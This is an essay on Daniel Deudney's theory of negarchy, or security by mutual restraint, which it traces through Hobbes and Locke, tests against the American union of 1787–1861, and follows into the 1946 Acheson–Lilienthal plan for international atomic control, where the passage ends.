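# Violence interdependence and negarchy: security by mutual restraint without a world sovereign

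## How the theory works: anarchy, hierarchy and mutual restraint

Republican security theory is an account of which political arrangements keep people safe from violence. Its fullest statement is Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007), which follows Western thinking about security from the Greek city-states to the nuclear age. Deudney argues that people are secure only where they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy. Anarchy is the absence of any authority above the actors, which does not imply disorder. Hierarchy is subordination to a ruler or central body that its subjects cannot restrain. Among states with nuclear weapons, he argues, neither provides security, and the solution is negarchy, an order in which the parties hold binding restraints over one another. People who draw up rules for advanced AI now face a similar choice between mutual restraint and a single controlling authority.

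Deudney uses "republican" to refer to republics, not the American party. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview with the blog Theory Talks, he defines a republic as a political association that rests on popular sovereignty and whose members limit one another's power, especially violent power. He contrasts his theory with the two leading schools of international relations. Realists, who explain world politics by the struggle of states for power and safety, write about violence. Liberals, who stress trade, institutions and law, write about interdependence, but only nonviolent kinds. Deudney thinks both schools have dropped the older question of how far people in a given space can do violent harm to one another, and what kind of order that calls for.

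### The domestic analogy and Hobbes's exception

Many arguments for a world sovereign start from a comparison between persons and states. In the theorist Hedley Bull's definition, which *Reflections on the domestic analogy* quotes in full, the inference is that because individuals must stand in awe of a common power in order to live in peace, states must too. If that is right, the institutions of domestic society have to be rebuilt on a world scale. The premise about individuals owes most to Thomas Hobbes, but he declined to draw the conclusion about states.

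In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the rough physical equality of people. They differ in strength, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, and two who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Each then has reason to fear the other, which Hobbes calls diffidence, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first, which he calls anticipation. Competition and glory also cause quarrels, but diffidence matters most here because it can set even unaggressive people against each other. Hobbes argues that people who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone if some of their neighbours enjoy conquest.

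Hobbes defines war as any period in which people know one another to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if they are not fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. During such a period, people have no reason to farm, build or trade because they can't count on keeping what they produce.

Hobbes doubts that the whole world was ever at war man against man, but he says that sovereigns always live in the "posture of Gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. By his own definition, this is a state of war. He does not call for a sovereign over the sovereigns, although his reasoning would lead one to expect it. The only reason he gives is that kings in this posture uphold the industry of their subjects, so the misery of individuals in the state of nature does not follow.

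Hobbes's exception for states depends on a factual premise he leaves unstated, that a seventeenth-century state was hard to destroy. Subjects could work because the guns were at the frontier and an enemy who broke through still took time to reach the interior. A farmer behind a line of forts could sow in spring with a fair hope of harvesting the crop. If a neighbour has a weapon that can pass over the forts and destroy the farm in an hour, Hobbes's reason for the exception no longer holds, but everything he wrote about equality, diffidence and anticipation still does.

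Bull made explicit the premise that states are much less vulnerable to violent attack than individuals, since killing one person is far easier than eliminating a state, according to an essay on the site E-International Relations. Lee (2010), in a summary of Bull, traces the point to Spinoza, who argued that a commonwealth can guard itself, while a single man is overcome by sleep. Bull added that security does not consume all of a state's energy, so its subjects can still live decently. He thought John Locke's state of nature described relations among states better than Hobbes's did. In Locke's version, each member judges its own case, and the resulting justice is crude and uncertain but better than none.

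Bull held that even in the nuclear age states are less vulnerable than individual people. Deudney disagrees, but he is partly answering a different question, which is whether destruction can come so fast and on such a scale that neither defence nor recovery helps. A state can be far harder to destroy than a person and still be destroyed in an afternoon, so Bull's comparison is true but does not show that anarchy among nuclear states is tolerable.

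Historians of Hobbes have other explanations for his silence about a world sovereign. Grewal, in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that Hobbes saw establishing well-ordered commonwealths as the single remedy for both civil strife and international disorder, and so had no need of a further tier of authority. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, argues that an artificial equality of power among states could keep them largely at peace, and that people can take a state apart and reassemble it after an invasion. Jaede's second point fits Deudney's reading well, because people can reassemble a state only if the invasion leaves something to reassemble. Grewal's explanation competes more directly with Deudney's, because if good government at home were enough for peace abroad, the destructiveness of weapons would matter much less.

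### Violence interdependence and the two anarchies

Deudney turns Hobbes's hidden premise into a variable, violence interdependence, which is the degree to which actors in a given space can do violent harm to one another. In his interview with Theory Talks, he names four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. Where violence interdependence is weak or strong, anarchy is nasty at times but tolerable, and the actors need no substantive government over them. He calls this second anarchy, and early modern Europe is the usual example. Where violence interdependence is intense, anarchy is incompatible with security. This is first anarchy, the condition in which Hobbes's individuals live.

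The material context sets the degree of violence interdependence, meaning the geography and technology that determine how much violence is possible, how fast and over what distance. If two neighbouring kingdoms have a border quarrel, a king who wants to attack has to raise an army over months, march it for weeks and then besiege fortified towns. His neighbour sees the preparations, calls on allies and mans the walls. A king who loses the first battle loses a province. Each king can therefore wait to see what the other does without risking much.

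If the same two kings, with the same quarrel and ambitions, both had nuclear missiles, an attack would take half an hour and could kill most of the people in the other kingdom's cities. Because waiting might be fatal, each king would have a new reason to strike early and would know that the other had it too. Second anarchy would have become first anarchy, although neither king had grown more aggressive. Hobbes's category of diffidence explains this change, because fear of a neighbour rises with what the neighbour can do, whatever he wants.

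In this account, the material context may restrain violence, as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons does, or people may have to construct the restraint themselves (Inoguchi 2008, in a review of *Bounding Power*). A sea that takes weeks to cross restrains the people on both shores without any effort on their part. When ships or missiles shorten the crossing, that natural restraint disappears and people have to build a replacement. Deudney reads the long history of republics as a series of such replacements over ever larger areas. He told the World Government Research Network in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016) that, with nuclear weapons, violence interdependence has become intense across the whole world.

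Deudney concludes that how states should protect themselves depends on the technology of violence. The familiar approach, which he calls the "real-state" mode of protection, is to concentrate violent capability, mobilise it and use it. This works, he argues, where violence is scarce and slow, but makes everyone less safe where it is abundant and fast. Security then requires fewer weapons, which are slower to use and controlled by more than one actor. Realists, by contrast, tend to treat the real-state approach as sound advice at all times.

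The theory's weak point is that its four degrees of interdependence rank situations without measuring them, so somebody has to judge where "strong" ends and "intense" begins. If analysts call interdependence intense only after an anarchy has proved intolerable, the claim that intense interdependence makes anarchy intolerable becomes true by definition and explains nothing. Analysts can avoid this only by fixing the degree beforehand from things they can observe: the destructive power available, the time an attack takes, the distance it covers, and the victim's chances of defence and recovery.

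### The danger from government

Deudney rejects a single world authority as the remedy for anarchy, even though intense violence interdependence makes anarchy unbearable and now covers the world. In the first chapter of *Bounding Power* he writes that governments can pose "as severe a security threat as first anarchy". He regards the two extremes, anarchy and hierarchy, as fundamentally alike because neither adequately restrains violence against the human body, whether it comes from a neighbour or the police.

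In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke made the classic comparison between the state of nature and absolute rule. He argued that people who leave the state of nature by giving a ruler absolute and arbitrary power have disarmed themselves and armed him. A person is much worse off, in his view, under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 men acting separately.

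The number of possible attackers is the same on both sides of the comparison, but only the commander's men are coordinated. The single men have no common purpose, and a person who faces them keeps the liberty to defend himself on roughly equal terms. The commander can bring the whole force against one victim at once. Locke writes that nobody can be sure the will of such a man is better than that of other men, though his force is 100,000 times stronger.

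Hobbes would reply that any attempt to divide supreme power ends in civil war. He wrote in *De Cive*, "There cannot be a mixed state". In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) quotes this line as an error. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on whether divided power has ever lasted, and for how long.

Locke supports Deudney less on this point than the famous comparison suggests. His remedy for arbitrary power is settled law, made by an assembly whose members then go home and live under it, and carried out by different people. He does not want to divide the armed force. He writes that it is "almost impracticable" to place the force of the commonwealth in distinct hands that are not subordinate to one another, and that public force under different commands would sooner or later bring disorder and ruin. Like Hobbes, he also left relations between commonwealths in the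 state of nature, for prudent officials to manage as best they could. Deudney can cite Locke on the danger of hierarchy, but he has to rely on later writers and on cases to support the claim that several parties can safely share control over violence.

### Negarchy

Negarchy is order through authoritative mutual restraints, in which no actor is free to use violence at will and none rules the rest. Deudney coined the word in the 1995 article, whose notes quote a distinction from the American politician John C. Calhoun. He distinguished positive power, the power of acting, which makes the government, from negative power, the power of preventing or arresting action, which makes the constitution. A negarchy distributes negative power widely. For example, if a bank box opens only when two people turn their keys, neither can open it alone or command the other to open it.

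In 1995 Deudney called negarchy an intermediary structure, as though it lay halfway along a line from anarchy to hierarchy. On such a line, every added restraint is a step towards a ruler. He later came to prefer a triangle with anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy at its corners, which allows the parties to tighten the restraints on one another without giving anyone more power to command. Inoguchi still reads the theory in the older way, as combining degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life. That is a fair description of many federations, but it leaves out the claim that mutual restraint is a kind of order in its own right.

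In the chapter *Anarchy*, the international relations theorist Jack Donnelly (2023) argues that anarchy is not an ordering principle and has no determinate effects. We can know that a system has no government without knowing how it is ordered. His main target is Kenneth Waltz, the realist who derived the behaviour of states from anarchy alone. The criticism applies less to Deudney, because he attributes insecurity to anarchy combined with intense violence interdependence and expects quite different results when the interdependence is weak. It does count against his triangle, however, because the anarchy corner may be only the absence of government.

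Negarchy differs from a balance of power in that its members have accepted rules about who may use force and when. In a balance of power, states check one another by being strong enough to resist, alone or in alliance. Each stays free to arm, change sides and attack when it likes its chances. Nobody has the authority to stop it, and the check lasts only as long as the distribution of strength that produced it. Negarchies also use balances (Deudney writes of balances "all the way up and down"), but a member that overrides another's veto breaks a binding obligation as well as upsetting the balance.

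Deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate, is also mutual and also prevents violence, but it works by influencing the other side's will. It leaves the weapons ready and lets each government decide whether to fire. Mutual restraint instead limits capability, because the parties remove weapons, slow them down, or make their use depend on somebody else's consent. For this reason, Deudney separates himself from those he calls deterrence statists. In his view, they differ from planners of nuclear war mainly over how many weapons a state needs, while advocates of arms control ask states to restrain their arms reciprocally, which states had very rarely done before.

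Negarchy is hardest to distinguish from a federal state. A federal state such as Germany or the present United States divides power between a centre and its parts, and its courts and vetoes restrain officials. Deudney counts this kind of republican government as internally negarchical. But the centre of a federal state holds the monopoly of legitimate violence, and a province that defies it by force will lose. In a union of states, the members keep enough force, and enough authority over it, to restrain the centre as well as one another. His historical example is the American union before the Civil War, which had no such monopoly, although its member states lacked the autonomy of independent countries. German jurists called a union of states a *Staatenbund* and a federal state a *Bundesstaat*.

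### World government without a world state

These distinctions explain why Deudney can think, without contradiction, that the world needs a government but should not have a state. Most people treat the two as synonyms, he argues, because they assume that every government is a hierarchy. He uses "world state" to mean the modern nation-state enlarged to cover the planet, with authority and capability concentrated at the centre and a monopoly of legitimate force. By "world government" he means any authoritative arrangement that takes the world out of anarchy, which may consist entirely of restraints that the members hold over one another. Deudney credits the novelist H. G. Wells with an early version of the idea.

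Deudney's objection to a world state follows from the half of the theory that concerns rulers. If one body commanded all the force on Earth, everyone would be in the position of Locke's subject, with no other power to flee to or call on. He also thinks such a state is unlikely to arise, because nuclear weapons have made it easy for states to destroy one another but have made conquest hard. He expects either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy through increasingly authoritative mutual restraints, with states reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use.

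This usage makes "world government" a very broad term. Deudney himself remarks that, in a broad sense, anyone who studies international organisations is studying it. The word "authoritative" has to limit the term. A treaty that a party can ignore whenever it suits leaves that party in anarchy, whatever the treaty is called, and an institution belongs to world government only to the extent that its members cannot in practice set its restraints aside. Inoguchi raises a different difficulty, that the book leaves unclear how states would reach a world government without the violence and rigid hierarchy that, according to the theory, they should avoid. Deudney's list of restraints shows which way states would move, but it does not explain why a government that feels safer with its weapons would take the first step.

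### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Protecting people from violence is a primary task of political order, though not its only one. (Normative.)
2. Insecurity results from the absence of restraints on violent power, and security from their presence. (Largely conceptual.)
3. Such restraints come either from the material context or from arrangements that people build. (Conceptual.)
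4. Where violence interdependence is intense, actors without any authority above them cannot be secure. (Empirical.)
5. Technology has enlarged the space in which violence interdependence is intense, and nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole world. (Empirical.)
6. A government that its subjects cannot restrain threatens them as gravely as first anarchy does. (Empirical.)
7. Actors can build binding mutual restraints that hold without a ruler, and can do so on the scale that premise 5 requires. (Empirical.)
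8. Therefore security now requires, and can have, a negarchy that covers the world. (Conclusion.)

Premises 4 and 5 rule out anarchy and premise 6 rules out hierarchy, but none of them shows that a third option is available. If 4, 5 and 6 are true and 7 is false, no safe order exists, and the only choice is between the dangers of anarchy and those of hierarchy. A defender of a single authority can therefore accept most of what Deudney says and attack only premise 7.

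Premise 6 is open to a narrower objection. Many governments have killed their subjects in great numbers, which shows that an unrestrained ruler can be as dangerous as anarchy. To rule out hierarchy, Deudney needs the stronger claim that unrestrained rulers are generally as dangerous as anarchy. Someone who expects first anarchy to almost certainly end in destruction could reasonably prefer a ruler who might turn out to be decent.

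Premise 4 is hard to test for nuclear weapons, the case that matters most. Some readers will take the fact that no state has used one in war since 1945 as evidence that anarchy among nuclear states is survivable. Deudney replies that nobody has good grounds for a confident estimate of how likely nuclear use is, or of what would follow it. He is right that a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the chance of a rare one. But for the same reason, he cannot show that the chance is intolerable. His remaining argument is the size of the possible loss, which many people will find sufficient.

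Deudney does not claim that *Bounding Power* settles these matters. In the 2016 interview, Deudney calls the book a reconstruction that deliberately stopped short of extending the arguments it treated. A reconstruction recovers what earlier thinkers argued and shows how their arguments fit together. It is not a systematic test, which would need cases chosen without regard to their outcomes and a way to tell success from failure. Deudney also says that leaving anarchy on a global scale is essentially unprecedented and that the best inherited theory barely addresses it. Inoguchi adds that the tradition is Western, although comparable ideas appear in the political histories of many other countries.

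### Five questions for any case

The theory's empirical premises can be checked, at least in part, against arrangements people have tried or proposed, by asking five questions about each.

1. How vulnerable are the parties to one another? The answer depends on how much harm each can do, how quickly and from how far away, and on whether the victim could recover. Where vulnerability is low, a peaceful record is weak evidence for mutual restraint, since anarchy might have been tolerable anyway.

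2. Who can stop whom? In a negarchy each party, or some combination of the others, can block a member that moves to use force or to acquire a forbidden capability. If only one party can do the blocking, the arrangement is a hierarchy under a politer name. If nobody can, it is anarchy with a treaty attached.

3. How do violations come to light? Two intervals matter here. Detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other parties. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn permitted capacity into a forbidden capability. The others must discover the violation and respond to it before the breakout time has run out, so an inspection system that is adequate for a slow technology may be useless for a fast one.

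4. What happens to a violator? The others may protest, withdraw their own concessions, impose penalties or use force. A response that costs the enforcing parties more than the violation does is one they may never carry out, and the violator can work that out in advance.

5. Who restrains the enforcer? A body strong enough to punish any violator may be strong enough to rule all the members, which returns them to the position of Locke's disarmed subject. The members need some hold over it that survives a quarrel, such as control of its funds, a veto over its use of force, or forces of their own that it cannot command.

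## The American union of states, 1787–1861

Deudney's main evidence that parties can restrain one another without a ruler is the United States from the drafting of its Constitution in 1787 to the outbreak of the Civil War in 1861. In *The Philadelphian system*, he names this order after the city where the delegates met. He counts it as neither a single state nor a system of independent ones. Alexis de Tocqueville, whom Deudney quotes, described "two governments, completely separate and almost independent" and twenty-four small sovereign nations. Ordinary speech reflected this. According to the historian James McPherson, Americans generally treated "United States" as a plural noun before 1861 and as a singular one after 1865.

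### What the founders feared

Deudney takes the founders' reasoning from *The Federalist*. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote these newspaper essays in 1787 and 1788, under the shared name Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. The thirteen states then had only a loose league, whose Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not make them comply. Publius feared war among the states, rebellion, foreign attack and a despotic central government.

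In *The Federalist 6* (1787), Hamilton disputed the expectation of some opponents of the Constitution that commercial republics would live peacefully side by side. Sparta, Athens, Rome and Carthage were all republics, he argued, two of them commercial, and they fought as often as the monarchies around them. He thought neighbours were natural enemies unless a common constitution removed their reasons for jealousy. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had already fought over the Wyoming Valley.

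In *The Federalist 8* (1787), Hamilton argued that wars among disunited American states would end in despotism. In Europe, fortresses and professional armies slowed invaders, so a campaign usually gained only a few towns. The American states had neither, and a populous state could easily overrun a smaller one, though it would struggle to hold what it took. The weaker states would therefore be the first to raise standing armies and strengthen their executives, and the stronger states would soon copy them. Citizens living in constant alarm would come to see soldiers as their protectors, then as their superiors and finally as their masters. Hamilton wrote that people "become willing to run the risk of being less free" in order to be safer. In Deudney's terms, anarchy among the states would have produced hierarchy inside each of them.

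In 1786, the year before the Constitution was drafted, debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under a former officer, Daniel Shays. The state's militia refused to suppress them, as Deudney notes, and Congress tried but failed to raise a force. Foreign powers also held neighboring territory, with Britain in Canada and Spain in Florida and Louisiana. Publius expected the American states, if separate, to align with different foreign nations, according to the University of Louisville's *On Union, Disunion, and the Extended Republic*.

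Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. Americans would divide power between the state and federal governments, and then within each government among separate departments whose officials had reasons to resist one another. He also feared oppression by majorities, arguing that where a stronger faction can easily oppress a weaker one, anarchy reigns as truly as in a state of nature. He expected a large union to contain so many different interests that a majority could seldom combine for an unjust purpose.

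### How the restraints worked

Under the Constitution, no state may keep troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress, or go to war unless an enemy invades it or is about to. But each state kept its militia, a part-time force of ordinary citizens under officers the state appointed. Congress could call out the militia only to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. The states thus gave up the forces best suited to attacking one another and kept a large force that was slow to gather and fought best near home. According to *The Militia Clauses and the Original War Powers* (Daus-Haberle, 2021), the militia was so popular that supporters of an army had to criticise it before the public would consider having an army.

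In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison estimated that a country could support a standing army of at most one hundredth of its population, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. The states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens. The actual federal army was much smaller, with about 700 men in 1789 and fewer than 3,000 in 1803, when the militia returns listed roughly half a million. In 1860 the army had about 16,000 men, and the militias had some three million on paper. These totals overstate the militias' strength, because many of the men had little training or no working weapon, and some of the returns behind the 1860 total were more than twenty years old.

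Madison's arithmetic also depended on the material context. He estimated that militiamen would outnumber regulars by roughly seventeen to one, and a farmer with a musket was a worse soldier than a regular, but not seventeen times worse. The same numbers would have been little protection against machine guns or aircraft.

The founders divided control over the decision to go to war as well as the means of fighting it. Only Congress could declare war, but the president commanded the forces. Congress could not fund an army for more than two years at a time. Delegates at Philadelphia considered two executives, like the consuls of Rome, but dropped the idea because they wanted a single commander in the field. In *Federalism and the Military Power of the United States*, Leider (2020) argues that splitting the military between the union and the states checked its misuse and made offensive war harder.

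Every state had two votes in the Senate, whatever its size. In *The Federalist 62* (1788), Madison called this equal vote both a recognition of the sovereignty that the states retained and an instrument for preserving it. No law could pass without the Senate, and the Constitution forbids even an amendment that would take away a state's equal vote without that state's consent. State legislatures chose the senators and tried to instruct them how to vote. Deudney thinks the Senate stopped working as an assembly of the states when the practice of instructing senators failed and national parties arose.

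The last restraint concerned enforcement. Hamilton blamed the weakness of the Confederation on its legislating for states. If a state disobeys, he argued in *The Federalist 16* (1787), the only remedy is force, and the immediate effect of using it is civil war. Federal law therefore had to reach individual citizens through courts and officers. If a Pennsylvania distiller refused to pay his tax, a marshal could arrest him without the federal government having to coerce the whole state. Each act of enforcement would stay small as long as the state kept out of the dispute.

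### The system under strain

In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a federal tax on whiskey and burned the tax inspector's house. After a judge certified that the courts could no longer enforce the law, as the Militia Act of 1792 required, President George Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania and three neighbouring states. The rebellion collapsed without a battle. Washington could not have relied on the regular army, which had fewer than 4,000 men, many of them fighting Native nations north of the Ohio River. He prevailed because the four state governments cooperated. If they had refused, he would have been nearly as helpless as Congress was during Shays' Rebellion.

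The states could refuse the president's call for militia. When the union went to war with Britain in 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut did so, arguing that nobody had invaded. Two years later, a British force routed a mostly militia American force outside Washington and burned the city's public buildings. The restraint that stopped the central government from misusing the states' forces also weakened the common defence.

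In the nullification crisis of 1832–33, a state intervened in a dispute between its citizens and the federal government. A South Carolina convention declared the federal tariff void within the state and threatened secession if the union used force to collect it. The doctrine came largely from Calhoun, whose idea of negative power Deudney later drew on. Calhoun held that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty and could therefore veto a federal law. President Andrew Jackson replied that disunion by armed force was treason. In March 1833 he signed two laws on the same day, one authorising force and the other cutting the tariff in steps. South Carolina had raised volunteers, but no other state joined it, and it withdrew its ordinance. The two sides could compromise because they were arguing about money, but they did not settle whether the states or the union had final authority over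 federal law.

Slavery required a more elaborate bargain. In 1820 Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and it banned slavery north of a line across most of the remaining western territory. States then entered in rough pairs: Arkansas with Michigan, Florida with Iowa, and Texas with Wisconsin. By 1848 there were fifteen slave states and fifteen free states. The free states had more people and therefore a majority in the House of Representatives, so slaveholders relied on the Senate to block laws against slavery. Deudney, following the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, likens these sectional compromises to European treaties.

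California upset the balance between free and slave states. The gold rush filled it with settlers who asked for admission as a free state, and no slave territory was ready to enter alongside it. The Compromise of 1850 admitted California, leaving sixteen free states and fifteen slave states. In return, the slave states got a harsher fugitive slave law, and Congress let the settlers of New Mexico and Utah decide whether to allow slavery. Minnesota and Oregon followed as free states in 1858 and 1859. After that, Deudney writes, the Southern position seemed irrecoverable without expansion into the Caribbean. Every new state brought two senators, which explains what the historian David Potter called a supreme paradox: Southerners who denied that the union was a nation wanted to enlarge it, while Northern nationalists mostly resisted.

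### Why it ended in civil war

The struggle over the territories led directly to the break, and Green (2023), in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, treats the territories as the cause of the split. In 1854 Congress repealed the Missouri line, and settlers in Kansas then began killing one another over slavery. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery's spread, without an electoral vote from any of the states that later formed the Confederacy. Seven of them seceded before he took office. Mississippi, in declaring its reasons for seceding, said its position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery".

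The seceding governments wanted to protect slavery, and they had welcomed federal power when it served that end. In its declaration of secession, South Carolina complained that Northern states had obstructed the return of fugitive slaves, so it was objecting to states that used their powers against a federal law. This counts against the claim by some later defenders of secession that the cause was states' rights.

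The design of the union affected how the quarrel turned out, though it did not cause it. The Constitution contained no rule on whether a state could leave, and the two sections accepted no common judge. Each seceding state already had a legislature, a governor and militia officers, so the Confederacy began with working governments and the beginnings of an army. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called on the states for 75,000 militiamen, and four more states seceded rather than supply them. Hamilton had predicted that using force against states would mean civil war. The war killed an estimated 600,000 to 750,000 people.

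Madison's forecast was less accurate. He expected all the states to oppose an overreaching federal government together, and he trusted that a large country would contain too many interests for any one to dominate. Slavery instead divided the states into two blocs. When the election of 1860 gave the presidency to one bloc, the other saw the federal government as an enemy, and the state forces that were supposed to restrain that government filled the ranks of both the Union and Confederate armies.

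Without slavery, the union might have settled its other disputes as it settled the tariff, though nobody can be sure. But the founders built protection for slavery into the system. They counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when they allotted seats in the House, and they required free states to return people who escaped. The vetoes that kept the centre from dominating the states also kept it from ending slavery by ordinary law. The war was therefore partly a result of the union's design, because strong vetoes for members make it hard to correct a grave wrong that some of them are determined to keep.

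### Was the union already a state?

Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, saw the founding as an event in the history of one nation, exceptional in size but not in form. On this view, the states were never separate powers that had to overcome anarchy. Deudney replies that the colonists' shared culture was English, not distinctively American. He adds that if ethnic identity had driven the break with Britain, the French Canadians would have rebelled rather than the English colonists. In Vermont, which joined only in 1791, some influential people considered making it a British protectorate or a neutral country like Switzerland. A common identity made union easier but did not guarantee it in the 1780s.

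Historians who stress the power of the new government raise a different objection. Max Edling, in *A Revolution in Favor of Government* (2003), argues that its supporters meant to build a state that could tax, borrow and fight. *The International Dimension of the Federal Constitution* (2014), a survey of the field, reports that the opposing view, that the founders were mainly making peace among the states, has influenced historians who study later decades more than those who study the founding. Edling's evidence is strong on money. The federal government bought Louisiana in 1803 and defeated Mexico in the 1840s, which a mere league could hardly have done.

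But a government can be strong abroad and still lack a monopoly of force at home. Leider (2021), in *The State's Monopoly of Force and the Right to Bear Arms*, argues against the view that American government should have such a monopoly. Fletcher (2023) suggests that it may have one, because the constitutions of forty-eight states subordinate the military to civil power. Those clauses settle who controls the forces inside a state, but not the dispute before 1861, which was between the states and the union.

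The blog review *The Long View* criticizes Deudney from the opposite direction, inferring that the early union differed only in degree from the post-Napoleonic Europe of the Congress of Vienna. That underrates the federal courts and the taxes that Congress laid directly on citizens, since Europe as a whole had neither. The crises show the union's power more exactly than either label does. The union could put down a local rising with the states' help and face down one isolated state, but it needed four years of war to overcome eleven states together.

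### The shelter of the ocean

Hamilton supplied the best evidence for the objection that geography protected American liberty. He wrote that Britain had kept its liberty largely because the sea and its navy spared it a large army, and that on the continent it would probably have fallen under the absolute power of one man. He thought the American union could enjoy a similar position for ages because Europe was far away. Without that distance, Congress would have needed an army so large that Madison's comparison of it with the militia would no longer have held.

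Deudney accepts that conditions of time and place helped the union to form. His defenders can add that Hamilton linked the ocean's protection to the union. The ocean could keep out European armies, but it could not stop Virginia from arming against Pennsylvania, and Hamilton argued that disunited states would soon arm against each other as the powers of Europe did.

That reply explains why the states needed restraints, but it also shows a limit of the case. States with muskets and poor roads could plunder one another but not destroy one another in a day. On Deudney's scale, violence interdependence among them was strong rather than intense. The union is therefore evidence that mutual restraint can work where a mistake is survivable, but not that it works where one mistake is fatal.

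### Native nations and slavery

Critics of the republican tradition object that it celebrates liberty among citizens and leaves out the people they ruled or expelled. In their view, republics such as the Dutch and the American secured freedom at home partly through conquest, colonies and slavery, so a theory modeled on the American union helps excuse an empire. They also fault Deudney for calling slavery "a radically anti-liberal relic of pre-liberal society" when it was a large part of the economy. In 1860 the slave states held nearly four million people in bondage.

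The events of 1832 support the critics. In March the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it, though he threatened South Carolina with troops later that year. In 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps a quarter died. Ablavsky (2019), in the *Yale Law Journal*, counts Native nations among the rivals to state authority before the Constitution, whose drafters protected state power. The Supreme Court described the outcome in 1886, when it wrote that "there exists within the broad domain of sovereignty but these two", the United States and the states.

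The sectional bargain required a supply of new states, and new states required land that belonged to other people, so relations among the states were not independent of their treatment of Native peoples. A defender of the theory can answer that it concerns relations among members, and that a restraint on Georgia's conduct towards Virginia may be effective even if Georgia treats the Cherokee brutally, but that is not enough when the two are connected. Deudney remarks that the frontier let Americans satisfy their hunger for land by migration and purchase instead of the popular imperialism of ancient Athens, but the people already living there had good reason to see little difference. He also concedes that American aggression against Native peoples, many of whom had participatory governments, casts doubt on the idea that democracies do not fight each other.

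The members did restrain one another, but part of the burden of keeping peace among them fell on outsiders and on the people whom the members enslaved. Anyone who copies the model has to ask who is outside it and what those people can do to protect themselves.

### What the members had in common

The states of 1787 shared a language, English law and republican government, and they had just won a war together. The union had little trouble detecting violations and never needed an inspectorate, because a state that meant to attack its neighbour had to muster men over weeks or months in full view of newspaper editors, merchants and members of Congress. South Carolina's preparations in 1832 were public, and Jackson had time to threaten, bargain and wait.

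Like the American states, the Spanish American republics had an ocean between them and Europe, a common language and a recent war of independence, but they built no lasting union. Gran Colombia broke apart by 1831 after fighting Peru, and Chile went to war with a confederation of Peru and Bolivia in 1836. Shared culture and distance from Europe did not keep these republics at peace, so the American restraints probably partly explain the seven decades without war between member states. The comparison is rough, because Spain had left its colonies with far less practice in self-government than Britain had.

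Similarities among the states made it easier to agree on restraints in 1787, but they could not hold the American union together once slaveholders believed that the other members would eventually use the common government against slavery. In 1861 the two sides still shared a language, and the Confederates modelled their constitution closely on the one they were leaving. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the system could succeed internationally. Deudney has proposed applying the system to nuclear weapons, which would require it to work among governments that have much less in common than Massachusetts and South Carolina had, and whose weapons leave far less time to respond.

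## The 1946 plans to put atomic energy under one authority

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Two months later the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to decide what controls the United States should propose to the new United Nations. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. After seven weeks, they proposed in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a single international body should carry out every dangerous step in the use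 of atomic energy. Historians call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and some current proposals for a single authority over advanced AI use it as their model.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the plan that most people had in mind, in which governments would promise not to build bombs but would still develop atomic power at home, under inspection. Most of the steps for turning uranium ore into electricity are also steps for making a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to find out what its owners meant to do with the product.

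The consultants cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anybody. They doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also expected an agency that only carried out inspections to fall behind the science, because its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

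The consultants' main objection was political. If each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating even under inspection, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. Hobbes called this kind of distrust "diffidence". The consultants concluded that policing could not work, however ingenious it was, while the rivalry remained, so they set out to remove what the countries were competing for.

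### What the Authority would own

Control by a single authority looked possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can yield a nuclear explosive only with uranium's help. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control every later step in making nuclear explosives.

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. They listed mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enriching uranium, running the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Only an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would be allowed to do these things. It would own or lease the ore and own the mines, the plants and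 the stocks.

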